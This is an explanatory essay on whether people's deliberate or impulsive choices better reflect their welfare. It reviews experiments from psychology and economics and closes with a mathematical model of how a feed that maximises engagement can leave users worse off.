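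In an experiment that Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues published in 1993, 32 men held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it in for another 30 while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial therefore included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 men (69 percent) chose the longer one.

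Kahneman explained this with the *peak-end rule*, by which people judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last:

remembered pain ≈ (peak + end) / 2

If the pain stays at 8 out of 10 during the short trial and falls steadily from 8 to 6 during the extra half-minute of the long one, the short trial adds up to 60 × 8 = 480 and the long one to 480 + (30 × 7) = 690. But the rule gives 8 for the short trial and only 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as better even though it involved more pain in total.

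Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested the idea on 682 colonoscopy patients in a randomised trial published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end. This prolonged the procedure, but the extra time hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 in the other group, and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Fredrickson and Kahneman had also found that people largely ignored duration when they looked back on short films, both pleasant and unpleasant. Such films are closer than a colonoscopy to what a feed contains.

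If welfare is felt experience, the user's amusement at ten past eleven is part of her welfare, and her verdict at midnight is a report from memory that may leave out much of what she felt. The last few videos, which she didn't enjoy, could colour her view of the whole hour. A company that optimised for such verdicts might save its funniest video for last, which would improve her rating even though she would lose just as much sleep.

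However, people looking back may judge fairly well how pleasant an experience was, even if they fail to register how long it lasted. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of people's momentary ratings predicted their later evaluations about as well as the peak-end rule did, while duration had almost no effect. Considered judgements may therefore be a poor way to detect wasted time.

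The cold-water volunteers might reasonably have chosen the episode that left the better memory, since an episode lasts a minute or two and the memory may last for years. The economist Douglas Bernheim made a more general objection in 2016. Researchers can prompt people by phone throughout the day to rate how they feel, but the ratings don't show how much weight each moment should get. No one feels the sum of these ratings, so adding them with equal weights requires a further judgement about what makes a life go well.

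### Craving without pleasure

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that craving and enjoyment can occur separately in the brain. He uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on attention and behaviour, and "liking" to mean the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. He distinguishes both from wanting in the ordinary sense, in which a person has a goal and can explain it.

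Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats whose brains had lost almost all their dopamine no longer sought food and would have starved without artificial feeding. But the rats still showed normal facial reactions to sweetness when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. In a 2003 study by Susana Peciña and colleagues, mice bred to have unusually high dopamine levels went after a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice but gave no sign of enjoying it more.

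In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient, a state they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and began to nibble it, though they had never tasted the salt as pleasant. So an animal can "want" something it has never enjoyed.

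On this account, a craving is not evidence of pleasure or endorsement. The user who can't stop swiping during her second half-hour may be in a similar state, though the experiments concern rats, mice and drugs, and wanting and liking usually go together in ordinary life. The distinction between wanting and liking separates affective reactions that the contrast between feeling and reasoning groups together. A hedonist should take a laugh seriously as evidence of welfare but be somewhat suspicious of an urge to see the next video. However, rats' facial reactions don't prove conscious pleasure, which is what hedonists care about, and a platform that records a click has no comparable sign of liking.

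### "As judged by themselves"

Many economists would rather let each person apply her own theory of welfare than choose one for her. When Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves", they have in mind the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Reconstructing these choices from the imperfect ones people actually make is known as *preference purification*.

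Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to stay closer to real choices. They describe a choice situation as a pair, (X, d). X is the set of options. The *ancillary condition* d is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf would set aside, such as which option is the default or when she chooses. They then define a relation:

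x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available

Where P* holds, x is unambiguously better for her. Where her choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept that there is no clear answer.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. the user would set her phone to lock at 11:15, but at 11:15, with a video about to start, she would choose to keep watching. The options are the same and only the time of choosing differs, so P* ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation. Others would trust the later one, arguing that people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. We can't tell from the choices alone which view is right.

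Counting a user's choices doesn't settle which of them reflects her welfare, because the result depends on which choices we count. If she decides to watch another video forty times in a night and plans her bedtime perhaps once, watching is the more frequent choice. But if we asked her at each hour of the preceding day what she would choose for that night, she would probably choose sleep more often.

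Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made in *suspect* situations, where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options or failed to process the available information. A *mistake* is a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts her choices in sound situations. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. An analyst can see that these pedestrians are not choosing to be hit by a car without having a theory of the good life. Bernheim and Rangel also discuss addiction, citing neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when familiar cues are present. They recommend looking at choices made away from those cues, such as advance commitments.

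This rule supports step B much less than it seems to, because it discounts choices for being misinformed, and a quick choice can be well informed. If the user has lost track of time and thinks it is ten past eleven when it is midnight, her next swipe is suspect. But if she knows it is midnight and carries on, Bernheim and Rangel would need further evidence to discount her choice, perhaps that the autoplay cue distorts her forecast of how much she will enjoy the next video. That evidence would have to come from studies of feeds, since a finding about drugs may not transfer.

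### The reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues regard Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to Thaler and Sunstein's, and doubt that removing errors would leave consistent preferences. In one experiment they discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. As with the workers' snacks, the difference doesn't show which valuation was the error.

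Infante and colleagues ask the reader to imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with flawless attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. They think his choice could still depend on where the cake is, because no known rule of reasoning determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he breaks no rule by following his inclination towards whatever is nearer the front.

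Psychologists who accept dual processes usually think that System 1 is older and that System 2 evolved as an addition to it. Infante and colleagues infer that System 2 may mainly support decisions that start elsewhere, and that we have no reason to expect it to contain a complete set of preferences of its own. This counts against treating System 2 as the rational agent inside Joe. If they are right, step B could still mean that people choose better when they use controlled processing, but not that controlled processing uncovers preferences that were there all along.

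The objection matters most for close calls. SuperReasoner might be unable to rank a comedy clip against a documentary, and a company that claims to have found the user's true preference between them is probably inventing one. But SuperReasoner's reasons seem more likely to settle whether a tired person should watch a fortieth video she isn't enjoying.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can ask which preferences would be coherent without assuming that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them. That answers the charge of bad psychology, but several coherent sets of preferences may fit the same person, as the two prices for the mug suggest.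 The critics Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concede in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that one of their main targets, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence when people are well informed and thinking about their own interests, but he denies that welfare consists of satisfying preferences.

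Bernheim now thinks that "true preferences" are a fiction, and that people form an overall judgement only when a choice or a question requires one. They may weigh the same considerations differently in different circumstances. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. This version of the theory doesn't have to assume an inner rational agent, but it often yields a range where a ranking system needs a single number.

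Economists still disagree about who should judge a person's welfare when that person's choices change with the context. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies approaches by which of two axioms they rely on. Some economists insist that the preferences that matter for welfare stay the same across contexts, and others insist on consumer sovereignty. Robert Sugden defends consumer sovereignty and proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then do with them. For a feed, that might mean offering a bedtime lock and a choice of rankings, and leaving the rest to the user. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach has its own limitations. *Behavioral welfare economics* looks for a principle that people can accept even if they still disagree about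 the fundamental questions.

### Choices or answers

Most of these economists try to correct choices using other choices, whereas critics of engagement usually want to correct them using survey answers. Bernheim argues against giving answers the same standing as choices, because a person choosing for herself weighs everything that matters to her to select an outcome, while a person answering a question is selecting words. For example, a woman at a party may honestly say that she would be happier with wine, then take a soda because she has to drive home. She took "happier" to cover only part of what she cared about.

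People may also report their feelings dishonestly or change how they use the rating scale. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though such low ratings were common when people described some time in the past. People who have had colostomies report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. Bernheim suspects that they have come to use the middle of the scale for their new normal.

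He thinks answers can still help predict what people would choose if they were properly informed. He also considers a drinker who says, "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much!" He argues that if she means it, she would choose soda given the chance to commit herself in advance, so her complaint is evidence of another choice that an economist can respect. The user's remark at midnight can be treated the same way. A company could offer her a lock for the next evening and see whether she accepts it. Accepting would mean giving something up, so the offer would test her remark, although declining might show only that she expects to manage without the lock.

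### Do people want help with deliberating?

If each person is to judge her own welfare, she might also judge how much deliberation she wants. Sunstein put a version of this question to Americans in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* (2016) by asking them to choose between paired policies with the same aim. One policy in each pair was meant to inform people or help them think, such as factual information about smoking or a course in financial literacy. The other could work without much thought, such as graphic warnings or automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

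Majorities generally preferred the policy aimed at deliberation when Sunstein gave no information about which policy worked better, but many people switched when he asked them to assume that the other policy was significantly more effective. Many people therefore seem to value deliberation partly for its own sake and partly for its results, and will give up some of it for better results. These survey answers are stated preferences about policy, so they can't show that deliberation makes anyone's life go better. Using them to justify relying on survey answers would also be circular.

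The preferences Sunstein found may not even support the remedy that critics of engagement propose, which is to rank posts by a user's predicted survey answers. Such ranking changes what she sees without prompting her to think, so it resembles automatic enrolment more than a course in financial literacy. Someone with these preferences might rather have a clock on the screen, or be asked late at night whether she wants to go on, unless changing her feed worked much better.

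## Does deliberation lead to choices people are happier with?

A direct test of step B would give some people more opportunity to deliberate than others, then check how well their choices turned out by a standard that doesn't favour deliberation. Psychologists have varied the opportunity to deliberate many times, but they have checked the outcomes this way much less often. Several of the best-known experiments on impulse and self-control end once people have chosen.

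### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

In an experiment from Shiv and Fedorikhin's (1999) *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, 165 undergraduates memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number in one room and had to recall it in another. The longer number served as a memory load, like those in the reasoning experiments. On the way, each student came to a cart and took a ticket for either chocolate cake or fruit salad. Some students saw the real snacks and others saw only photographs. A second experiment used only real snacks, and its 69 students also rated how impulsive, careless and easily tempted they were.

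| Share choosing cake | Seven digits | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Real snacks | 63% | 41% |
| Photographs | 42% | 45% |
| Real snacks, more impulsive students | 84% | 40% |
| Real snacks, less impulsive students | 38% | 37% |

Students who saw the real cake reported about the same urge to take it whichever number they were holding in mind. The memory load therefore seems to have weakened whatever restrained the urge, without strengthening the urge. In the second experiment, the load changed the choices of only the more impulsive students.

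These figures show that people choose differently under load. Calling the fruit salad the better choice requires a further premise, such as that a small gain in health is worth more to these students than the pleasure of the cake. The students themselves rated the fruit salad at about 6 out of 7 and the cake at about 3, on scales running from harmful to beneficial and from foolish to wise. But in a follow-up experiment, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked students who had chosen under load whether they wanted to change their minds. About 90 percent of those who had picked the cake did not, and the share was similar among those who had picked the fruit. They answered right after choosing, when people may be rationalising an impulse, and they might have felt differently the next day.

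Joachim Vosgerau, Irene Scopelliti and Young Eun Huh dispute the usual interpretation of such experiments, that anyone who picks chocolate cake over fruit has failed at self-control. In a paper covered on BehavioralEconomics.com, they argue that the choice is a self-control failure only if it violates one of the person's long-term goals and the person expects to regret it. A student who isn't trying to eat less sugar may lose nothing by choosing the cake.

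The replication record is thin, and the results with real snacks only just reached statistical significance in the first experiment. In *Feeling and Thinking in Memory-Based versus Stimulus-Based Choices*, Rottenstreich, Sood and Brenner (2007) asked students which of four desserts on a written list they would most like. Fruit salad was chosen by 21 percent of students with no memory load, but by only 9 percent of those memorising seven digits. This supports the general idea, but it fits poorly with the earlier finding that load made no difference when students saw only photographs, since a written list is even less vivid. Only 12 percent of students who had to keep the four desserts in mind without a list chose fruit salad. The figure was 21 percent among those who first wrote down the desserts they remembered and then chose from their own list.

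Other findings of this kind have replicated poorly. *Learning From (Failed) Replications* describes a large effect of memory load on charitable giving that disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with the same protocol. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, a page in an online replication atlas, lists 38 studies from the journal that published the cake experiment. By a count of its entries, 24 failed to replicate, 7 had mixed results and 7 replicated. The cake experiment isn't among them, and FORRT cautions in *Has this study been replicated?* that its coverage is incomplete. Researchers may also prefer to repeat studies they already doubt. Even so, we should probably treat the 22-point difference as an upper estimate.

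### Films for tonight and films for next week

In an experiment published in 1999, Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman varied when people would get the films they chose. Participants picked from a list of 24 that mixed highbrow titles, such as *Schindler's List*, with lowbrow ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. More than half of the choices for the same day were lowbrow, compared with fewer than a third of those for the latest date.

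Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2009. They analysed four months of records from an Australian online DVD rental company, and scored each film by how far it was a "should" film, such as a documentary, or a "want" film, such as an action film. The same customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers returned two films in the opposite order from the one in which they had rented them about 12 percent of the time, and this was roughly one percentage point more likely if the film rented first was more of a "should" film than the second. The effect is small, but the customers were spending their own money and didn't know anyone would study their rentals.

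Morewedge and colleagues describe the same pattern when they contrast Netflix watch lists with what people stream. We can't tell from either film study which films left people better off, just as we couldn't tell from the user's conflicting choices about her phone lock which one to trust. Milkman and colleagues found that the gap between "should" and "want" films narrowed as customers gained experience with the service. Customers may have learned to watch their documentaries sooner, or they may have changed their plans to fit their behaviour and stopped ordering documentaries they would never watch.

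The studies also test delay more than deliberation. Someone can decide in two seconds to watch *Schindler's List* next week because she feels she ought to see it. The results support the claim that people choose differently for later than for now, which is a different claim from step B.

### Explaining why you like a jam

The best-known evidence against step B comes from Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, who asked people to think about why they liked things. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked, from among the best on the market to among the worst. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average when they hadn't analysed their reasons, but at 0.11 when they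 had.

In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler thought that the two exercises did harm in different ways. Analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. A student who has to say why she likes a jam may mention its chunkiness because that is easy to name, and then rate the jams by how chunky they are. Rating every attribute can make the options look more alike than they are. Suppose a student cares far more about good teaching than anything else. One course scores 9 for teaching and 5 on each of five minor attributes, and another scores 4 for teaching and 6 on each of the others. If she averages all six ratings, both courses come out at about 5.7, and she no longer sees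 much reason to prefer the well-taught one.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for a matter of taste. In a forum discussion titled *Thinking Too Much*, one reader points out that if the experts rated the jams without introspecting, people who do introspect should be expected to disagree with them. A student who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't making a mistake, as long as she keeps liking it.

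Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) answered this objection by measuring how satisfied people were with their choices weeks later. About forty female students looked at five posters and each took one home. Some posters were reproductions of paintings by artists such as Monet, and others were humorous pictures with captions. About 5 percent of the control group chose a humorous poster, compared with about a third of the students who had first written about their reasons. When the researchers telephoned roughly three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group.

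This is close to the direct test that step B needs, because the students judged their own choices after living with them. Wilson and colleagues concede that a changed attitude isn't necessarily a worse one, and that reflection might leave a person better informed and less impulsive. They attribute the lower satisfaction to the new attitude being temporary. It is easier to explain what is funny about a caption than what is beautiful about a painting of water lilies, so students who looked for reasons found more of them for the humorous posters. A few weeks later, the reasons had faded and the original feeling had returned.

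The experiment was small and tested only a single low-stakes choice among posters, so it is weak evidence. The jam finding has some independent support, however. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic asked people either to predict how much others would like a set of advertisements or to estimate factual quantities. Giving reasons made the predictions worse but the estimates better. Introspection can also sometimes be accurate. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* cites several studies in which people were more confident when their choices were better.

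### Leaving it to the unconscious

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further than Wilson. He proposed that people can think unconsciously and handle far more information at once that way than they can consciously. On this view, someone choosing between flats should read the details, do a crossword, and then pick one. In 2006, he and his colleagues also reported that IKEA shoppers who had thought a lot about their purchases were less satisfied with them a few weeks later than those who had thought little. At a department store where people bought simpler things, those who had thought more were more satisfied. The shoppers weren't randomly assigned to think more or less, though, and people may think longest about purchases they already have doubts about.

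The main evidence came from experiments in which participants read about several cars or flats and then chose one, either after deliberating or after a distracting task. In six such experiments by supporters of unconscious thought theory, 62 percent of distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31 percent of those who deliberated. Other researchers struggled to reproduce the effect. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) did not find it among 98 students. The paper also combined 17 experiments and found that the largest effects tended to come from the smallest samples. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) did not find the effect in four experiments, even under conditions that a meta-analysis by the theory's supporters had identified as favourable.

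Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2023, first published 2015) ran a much larger test in *On making the right choice*. They showed 399 psychology students four cars and four flats, each with twelve properties. The best option had nine desirable properties, the worst had three and the other two had six. Each student made one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. The students chose the best option 58.2 percent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 percent after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce.

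Nieuwenstein and colleagues also compared how well two hypotheses predicted their data. One was that distraction makes no difference, and the other was that it helps about as much as supporters' own experiments had suggested. The data favoured no difference by a factor of 7.83. Someone who had started out thinking the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of

7.83 / (7.83 + 1) ≈ 0.89.

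They then combined 61 published effects, including their own. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. It fell to 0.018, effectively zero, once they corrected for small studies that had probably gone unpublished because their results were unwelcome. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also reports finding no benefit from distraction for medical decisions.

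The students who deliberated did no better than the students who solved a puzzle. Deliberating for longer didn't help either. Students who could stop whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average and did about as well as those who had to wait the full three minutes. One reason may be that the properties were no longer on the screen, so the students could deliberate only about what they remembered. Most people comparing real flats can look at the details again. The experiments also defined the best option by counting its desirable properties, so they couldn't show whether anyone would have been happy living there.

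### Choosing what is easy to justify

Wilson's students changed their minds because an experimenter had asked them for reasons. Christopher Hsee has argued that people look for reasons even when no one asks for them, and that they sometimes choose an option they can justify over one they expect to enjoy more. In a 1999 study, he described two chocolates to participants. One was small, heart-shaped and worth 50 cents, and the other was large, cockroach-shaped and worth two dollars. 46 percent thought they would enjoy the cockroach more, but 68 percent said they would choose it.

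In a 2003 paper with Jiao Zhang, Fang Yu and Yiheng Xi, Hsee called this tendency *lay rationalism*. People who want to be rational give extra weight to whatever looks like a rational consideration, such as monetary value, numbers or usefulness for a stated purpose. When choosing between two stereos, participants gave more weight to a feature described as an objective fact than they did when predicting which stereo they would enjoy. This extra weight is hard to defend if someone is buying a stereo only to listen to it.

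Lay rationalism is a more serious problem for step B than a lapse of attention, because it happens when people are trying to choose well. But Hsee's experiments compare choices with *predicted* enjoyment, and people may reasonably care about more than enjoyment. Someone who picks the larger chocolate may plan to share it, or may dislike waste. The case against choosing what one expects to enjoy less is strongest when enjoyment is the only purpose, as with a comedy clip but not a news report.

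Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, describe an experiment in which people were willing to pay for a reason. Students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine that they had passed, 54 percent would buy it, as would 57 percent of those told to imagine that they had failed. But when the result was due in two days, only 32 percent would buy the holiday straight away, while 61 percent would pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. For many of these students, the result would probably not have changed the decision, but it would have given them a reason for the holiday, either to celebrate passing or to console themselves for failing.

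Comparing options side by side can mislead people in a related way. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that comparison draws attention to differences people won't notice once they have only one of the options. Most of their participants would rather recall a failure while eating a large chocolate than recall a success while eating a small one. But among people who actually did one or the other, those who recalled a success were happier, and the size of the chocolate seemed to matter little. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* records one attempt to replicate the article, with mixed results.

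### Predicting one's own feelings

Deliberating about a choice usually involves predicting how its results will feel, and people make systematic errors in these predictions, which psychologists call *affective forecasts*. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students at a university that assigned them by lottery to one of twelve houses, where they would live for the rest of their degree. The students expected their house to make a large difference to their happiness. A year later, those in desirable houses were hardly happier than those in undesirable ones. The students had focused on the location and the buildings, which varied between houses, and given too little weight to the friendships they would have anywhere.

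Thinking about the decision for longer wouldn't necessarily have helped, since they might just have thought more about the buildings. Thinking about everyday life does seem to help. In experiments that Wilson and colleagues published in 2000, students predicted how they would feel in the days after their university's football team won or lost an important game. Those who had first written down how they would spend an ordinary day made less extreme predictions, because they had remembered that they would also be attending lectures and seeing friends.

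Researchers disagree about how large these errors are. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many studies had asked people to predict their feelings about an event and later asked how they felt in general, which would make accurate predictions look exaggerated. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. Also in 2012, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling showed that people can overestimate how strongly they will feel and still have some idea of who will feel better or worse. They found a correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings across earlier studies. A person choosing between two options needs only to know which will feel better, so exaggerating both equally would do no harm. But with a correlation of 0.28, people could still often choose the wrong option.

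People also mispredict the effects of deliberation. Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of their own prints to keep, and let some of them swap it later. Those who could swap liked their prints less than those whose choice was final. Yet most students who could pick between the two arrangements wanted the chance to swap. When people can still change a decision, they keep comparing the options, which seems to make them less happy with their choice.

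### What deliberation changes

The cake and poster experiments seem to conflict, but both fit a simple picture of what happens when people deliberate. Let F be how strongly a person feels drawn to an option, S how well the reasons she can put into words support it, and r the weight she gives to those reasons, between 0 and 1. Then

appeal = (1 − r)F + rS.

Memory load lowers r, and being asked for reasons raises it. Suppose the cake scores 8 for F and 3 for S, while the fruit salad scores 5 and 7. The cake's appeal is 8 − 5r and the fruit salad's is 5 + 2r, so she switches to the fruit salad when r passes 3/7. Now suppose a Monet scores 8 for F and 4 for S, while a humorous poster scores 5 and 8. Their appeals are 8 − 4r and 5 + 3r, so she also switches to the poster when r passes 3/7.

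In this picture, deliberation does the same thing in both cases. Whether it helps depends on whether F or S better predicts how the choice will turn out, and she can't learn that from r. Wilson and colleagues note that analysing reasons is especially likely to change people's attitudes when their feelings and beliefs about something already disagree. Critics of engagement care most about such cases, like that of a user who craves the next video but thinks watching it is a waste of time. Deliberation therefore has the most influence in cases where it could lead her to either a better or a worse choice.

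Deliberation is a better guide than feeling under three conditions. The first is that the costs come later. Feelings respond mostly to what is in front of a person, so she has to think about next week's stomach ache or tomorrow's tiredness to take it into account. The second is that she can state and combine the relevant facts, such as the quantities that McMackin and Slovic's participants estimated. The third is that the choice conflicts with a goal she already has. Deliberation can then remind her of that goal, but it might do little for someone who doesn't have the goal, for the reason Vosgerau and colleagues give.

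Affective reactions are a better guide than deliberation when people are choosing something to enjoy and the qualities that make it enjoyable are hard to describe. Deliberation is most likely to mislead them when some other quality, such as the chunkiness of a jam or the size of a chocolate, is easy to describe and sounds like a respectable reason. Inexperience increases this risk. Wilson and colleagues found that people who know little about a subject are more easily swayed by the reasons they happen to think of. These people are also the least able to tell whether those reasons are any good.

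Most of these experiments concern a single choice, but an evening spent on a feed involves several kinds. Deciding whether to stop at midnight meets all three conditions for deliberation, because the tiredness comes later, the user can count the hours until her alarm, and she meant to go to bed. Choosing the funnier of two comedy clips meets none of them, and she would probably do better to go by which one makes her laugh, without analyzing why. Choosing between a comedy clip and a documentary is harder to classify. She may really want to learn something, or she may just find the documentary easier to justify, like someone who picks the cockroach-shaped chocolate.

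## How can engagement rise while the user becomes worse off?

Deliberation is most likely to help a user when she has to decide whether to stop watching, but a feed may move her on to the next video before she thinks about it. Kleinberg and colleagues model this situation mathematically, with a company that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. The company assumes that longer sessions mean happier users and adjusts its feed to lengthen them. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from putting advertising revenue first.

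### One more item

The user watches items one at a time. An item she still wants is worth v to her on average. The time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere, so a wanted item leaves her better off by v − W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, so each one leaves her worse off by W.

Some items draw the user on to the next one before she has considered leaving, so she may stay after she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call the probability of this p, or *moreishness*, from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating. "System 1" is their label for the impulse to continue, and "System 2" is the forward-looking part of her, which weighs value against time. System 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long System 1 is likely to keep her there.

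A session has two parts. Let A be the expected number of items she wants. She watches one, and with probability q she is back where she started, so

A = 1 + qA, which gives A = 1/(1 − q).

Let B be the expected number of items she watches after she has had enough. With probability p she goes on to another item, and then faces the same risk again, so

B = p(1 + B), which gives B = p/(1 − p).

Adding the two parts together gives

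expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1. The table compares some feeds a company might offer her.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
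| As moreish as she will accept | 3 | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 28 |

Making the first feed very moreish almost triples the length of her sessions but cuts the utility she gets from them by nine-tenths. Making it interesting for longer lengthens her sessions just as much but almost triples her utility. A company that tested either change on some of its users would see sessions grow from 5 items to 14 and could not tell from that figure which change it had made.

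As the company raises p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11. Above that point she stays away, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They also try a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so her interest fades instead of ending at once. She behaves similarly, except that session length now rises in stretches separated by sudden drops, because she plans to leave earlier as the feed becomes more moreish.

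Here, "worse off" means that the user is worse off than she would be with a less moreish feed. In this model, she is never worse off on average than she would be without the app, because System 2 turns down any visit with a negative expected utility. Single sessions can still have negative utility. If every wanted item is worth exactly 3, about 41 percent of her sessions on the very moreish feed do, although the average session is worth 1.

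Her protection also depends on an accurate forecast. Suppose she believes p is 0.9, but it is really 0.95, so she watches 19 unwanted items per session. She expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 9. People make errors in predicting their own feelings, which suggests that this could happen, although someone who visits an app every day has many chances to correct her forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues also mention that a visit can bypass System 2. When a friend sends her a video through a different app, she may start watching without having decided to visit.

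### What makes sessions longer

Moreishness isn't the only reason a longer session can be a worse one. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the feed that maximises utility with the feed that maximises session length, out of all the feeds a company could offer. If the two differ in both utility and length, at least one of the following must be true of the feed with the longer sessions:

- It is more moreish.
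- It keeps people wanting more for longer (a higher q) but gives them less value per item (a lower v).

If the feed with longer sessions is no more moreish than the other, the extra length must come from a higher q. Its users then spend more time watching things they want and no more time watching things they don't. They can be worse off only if the things they want are worth less to them than those on the other feed.

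Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose v falls from 3 to 1.5 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, with p at zero throughout. Sessions double from 5 items to 10, and utility halves from 10 to 5. The user never acts on impulse, and she watches all ten videos because she still hasn't learned how to fix her tap. A company that relies on engagement can therefore misjudge the welfare of even a fully deliberate user, so the case for looking beyond engagement doesn't rest entirely on step C, the claim that engagement mainly records automatic processing.

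Moreishness isn't always bad, either. The qualities that make an item hard to leave may also make it more enjoyable by System 2's own standards. Suppose that v = 3 + p, with q at 0.8 and W at 1 as before. Utility is then highest when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items. The user gets a utility of 11.5, compared with 10 from a feed with no moreishness, even though she watches an average of 1.2 items that she doesn't want. Session length is highest when p is about 0.94, with almost 20 items and a utility of zero. A company that started at zero and made its feed more engaging would help her at first, but session length would keep rising after her utility began to fall. The early benefit also depends on how much value comes with the moreishness. If each unit of p added less than 0.2 to v in this example, the best feed would have no moreishness.

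Kleinberg and colleagues contrast the potato chips in their party example with salad, which a host can safely refill whenever the guests finish it. They also work out how well a "salad" company does by maximising engagement. Suppose that p is never above some small number a, and that every feed's value per item is within b of some typical value v₀. If L is the session length on the feed that is best for the user, then maximising engagement costs her at most

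2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a).

If a and b are both 0.1, v₀ is 3 and L is 5, she can lose at most about 1.3. So if the best feed would have given her 10, the most engaging one gives her at least about 8.7. But if a is 0.9, the second term alone is 27.9, which is more than 10, so the result no longer guarantees her any benefit.

The result implies that watch time is a good measure of what people want on a site where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Watch time also provides far more data than surveys could. But a company can't see how moreish or valuable its content is, so if it has only ever looked at watch time, it has no grounds for assuming that its site meets these conditions.

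### Finding out how moreish a feed is

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of feed a company has. The simplest check is whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. A more informative one is to ask people how satisfied they are after each session and compare the answers for short and long sessions.

Suppose the answers measure utility accurately. For the two feeds above that both have sessions of 14 items on average, the model gives these average utilities for sessions of different lengths:

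| Items in the session | Very moreish feed | Feed that is interesting for longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 40 |
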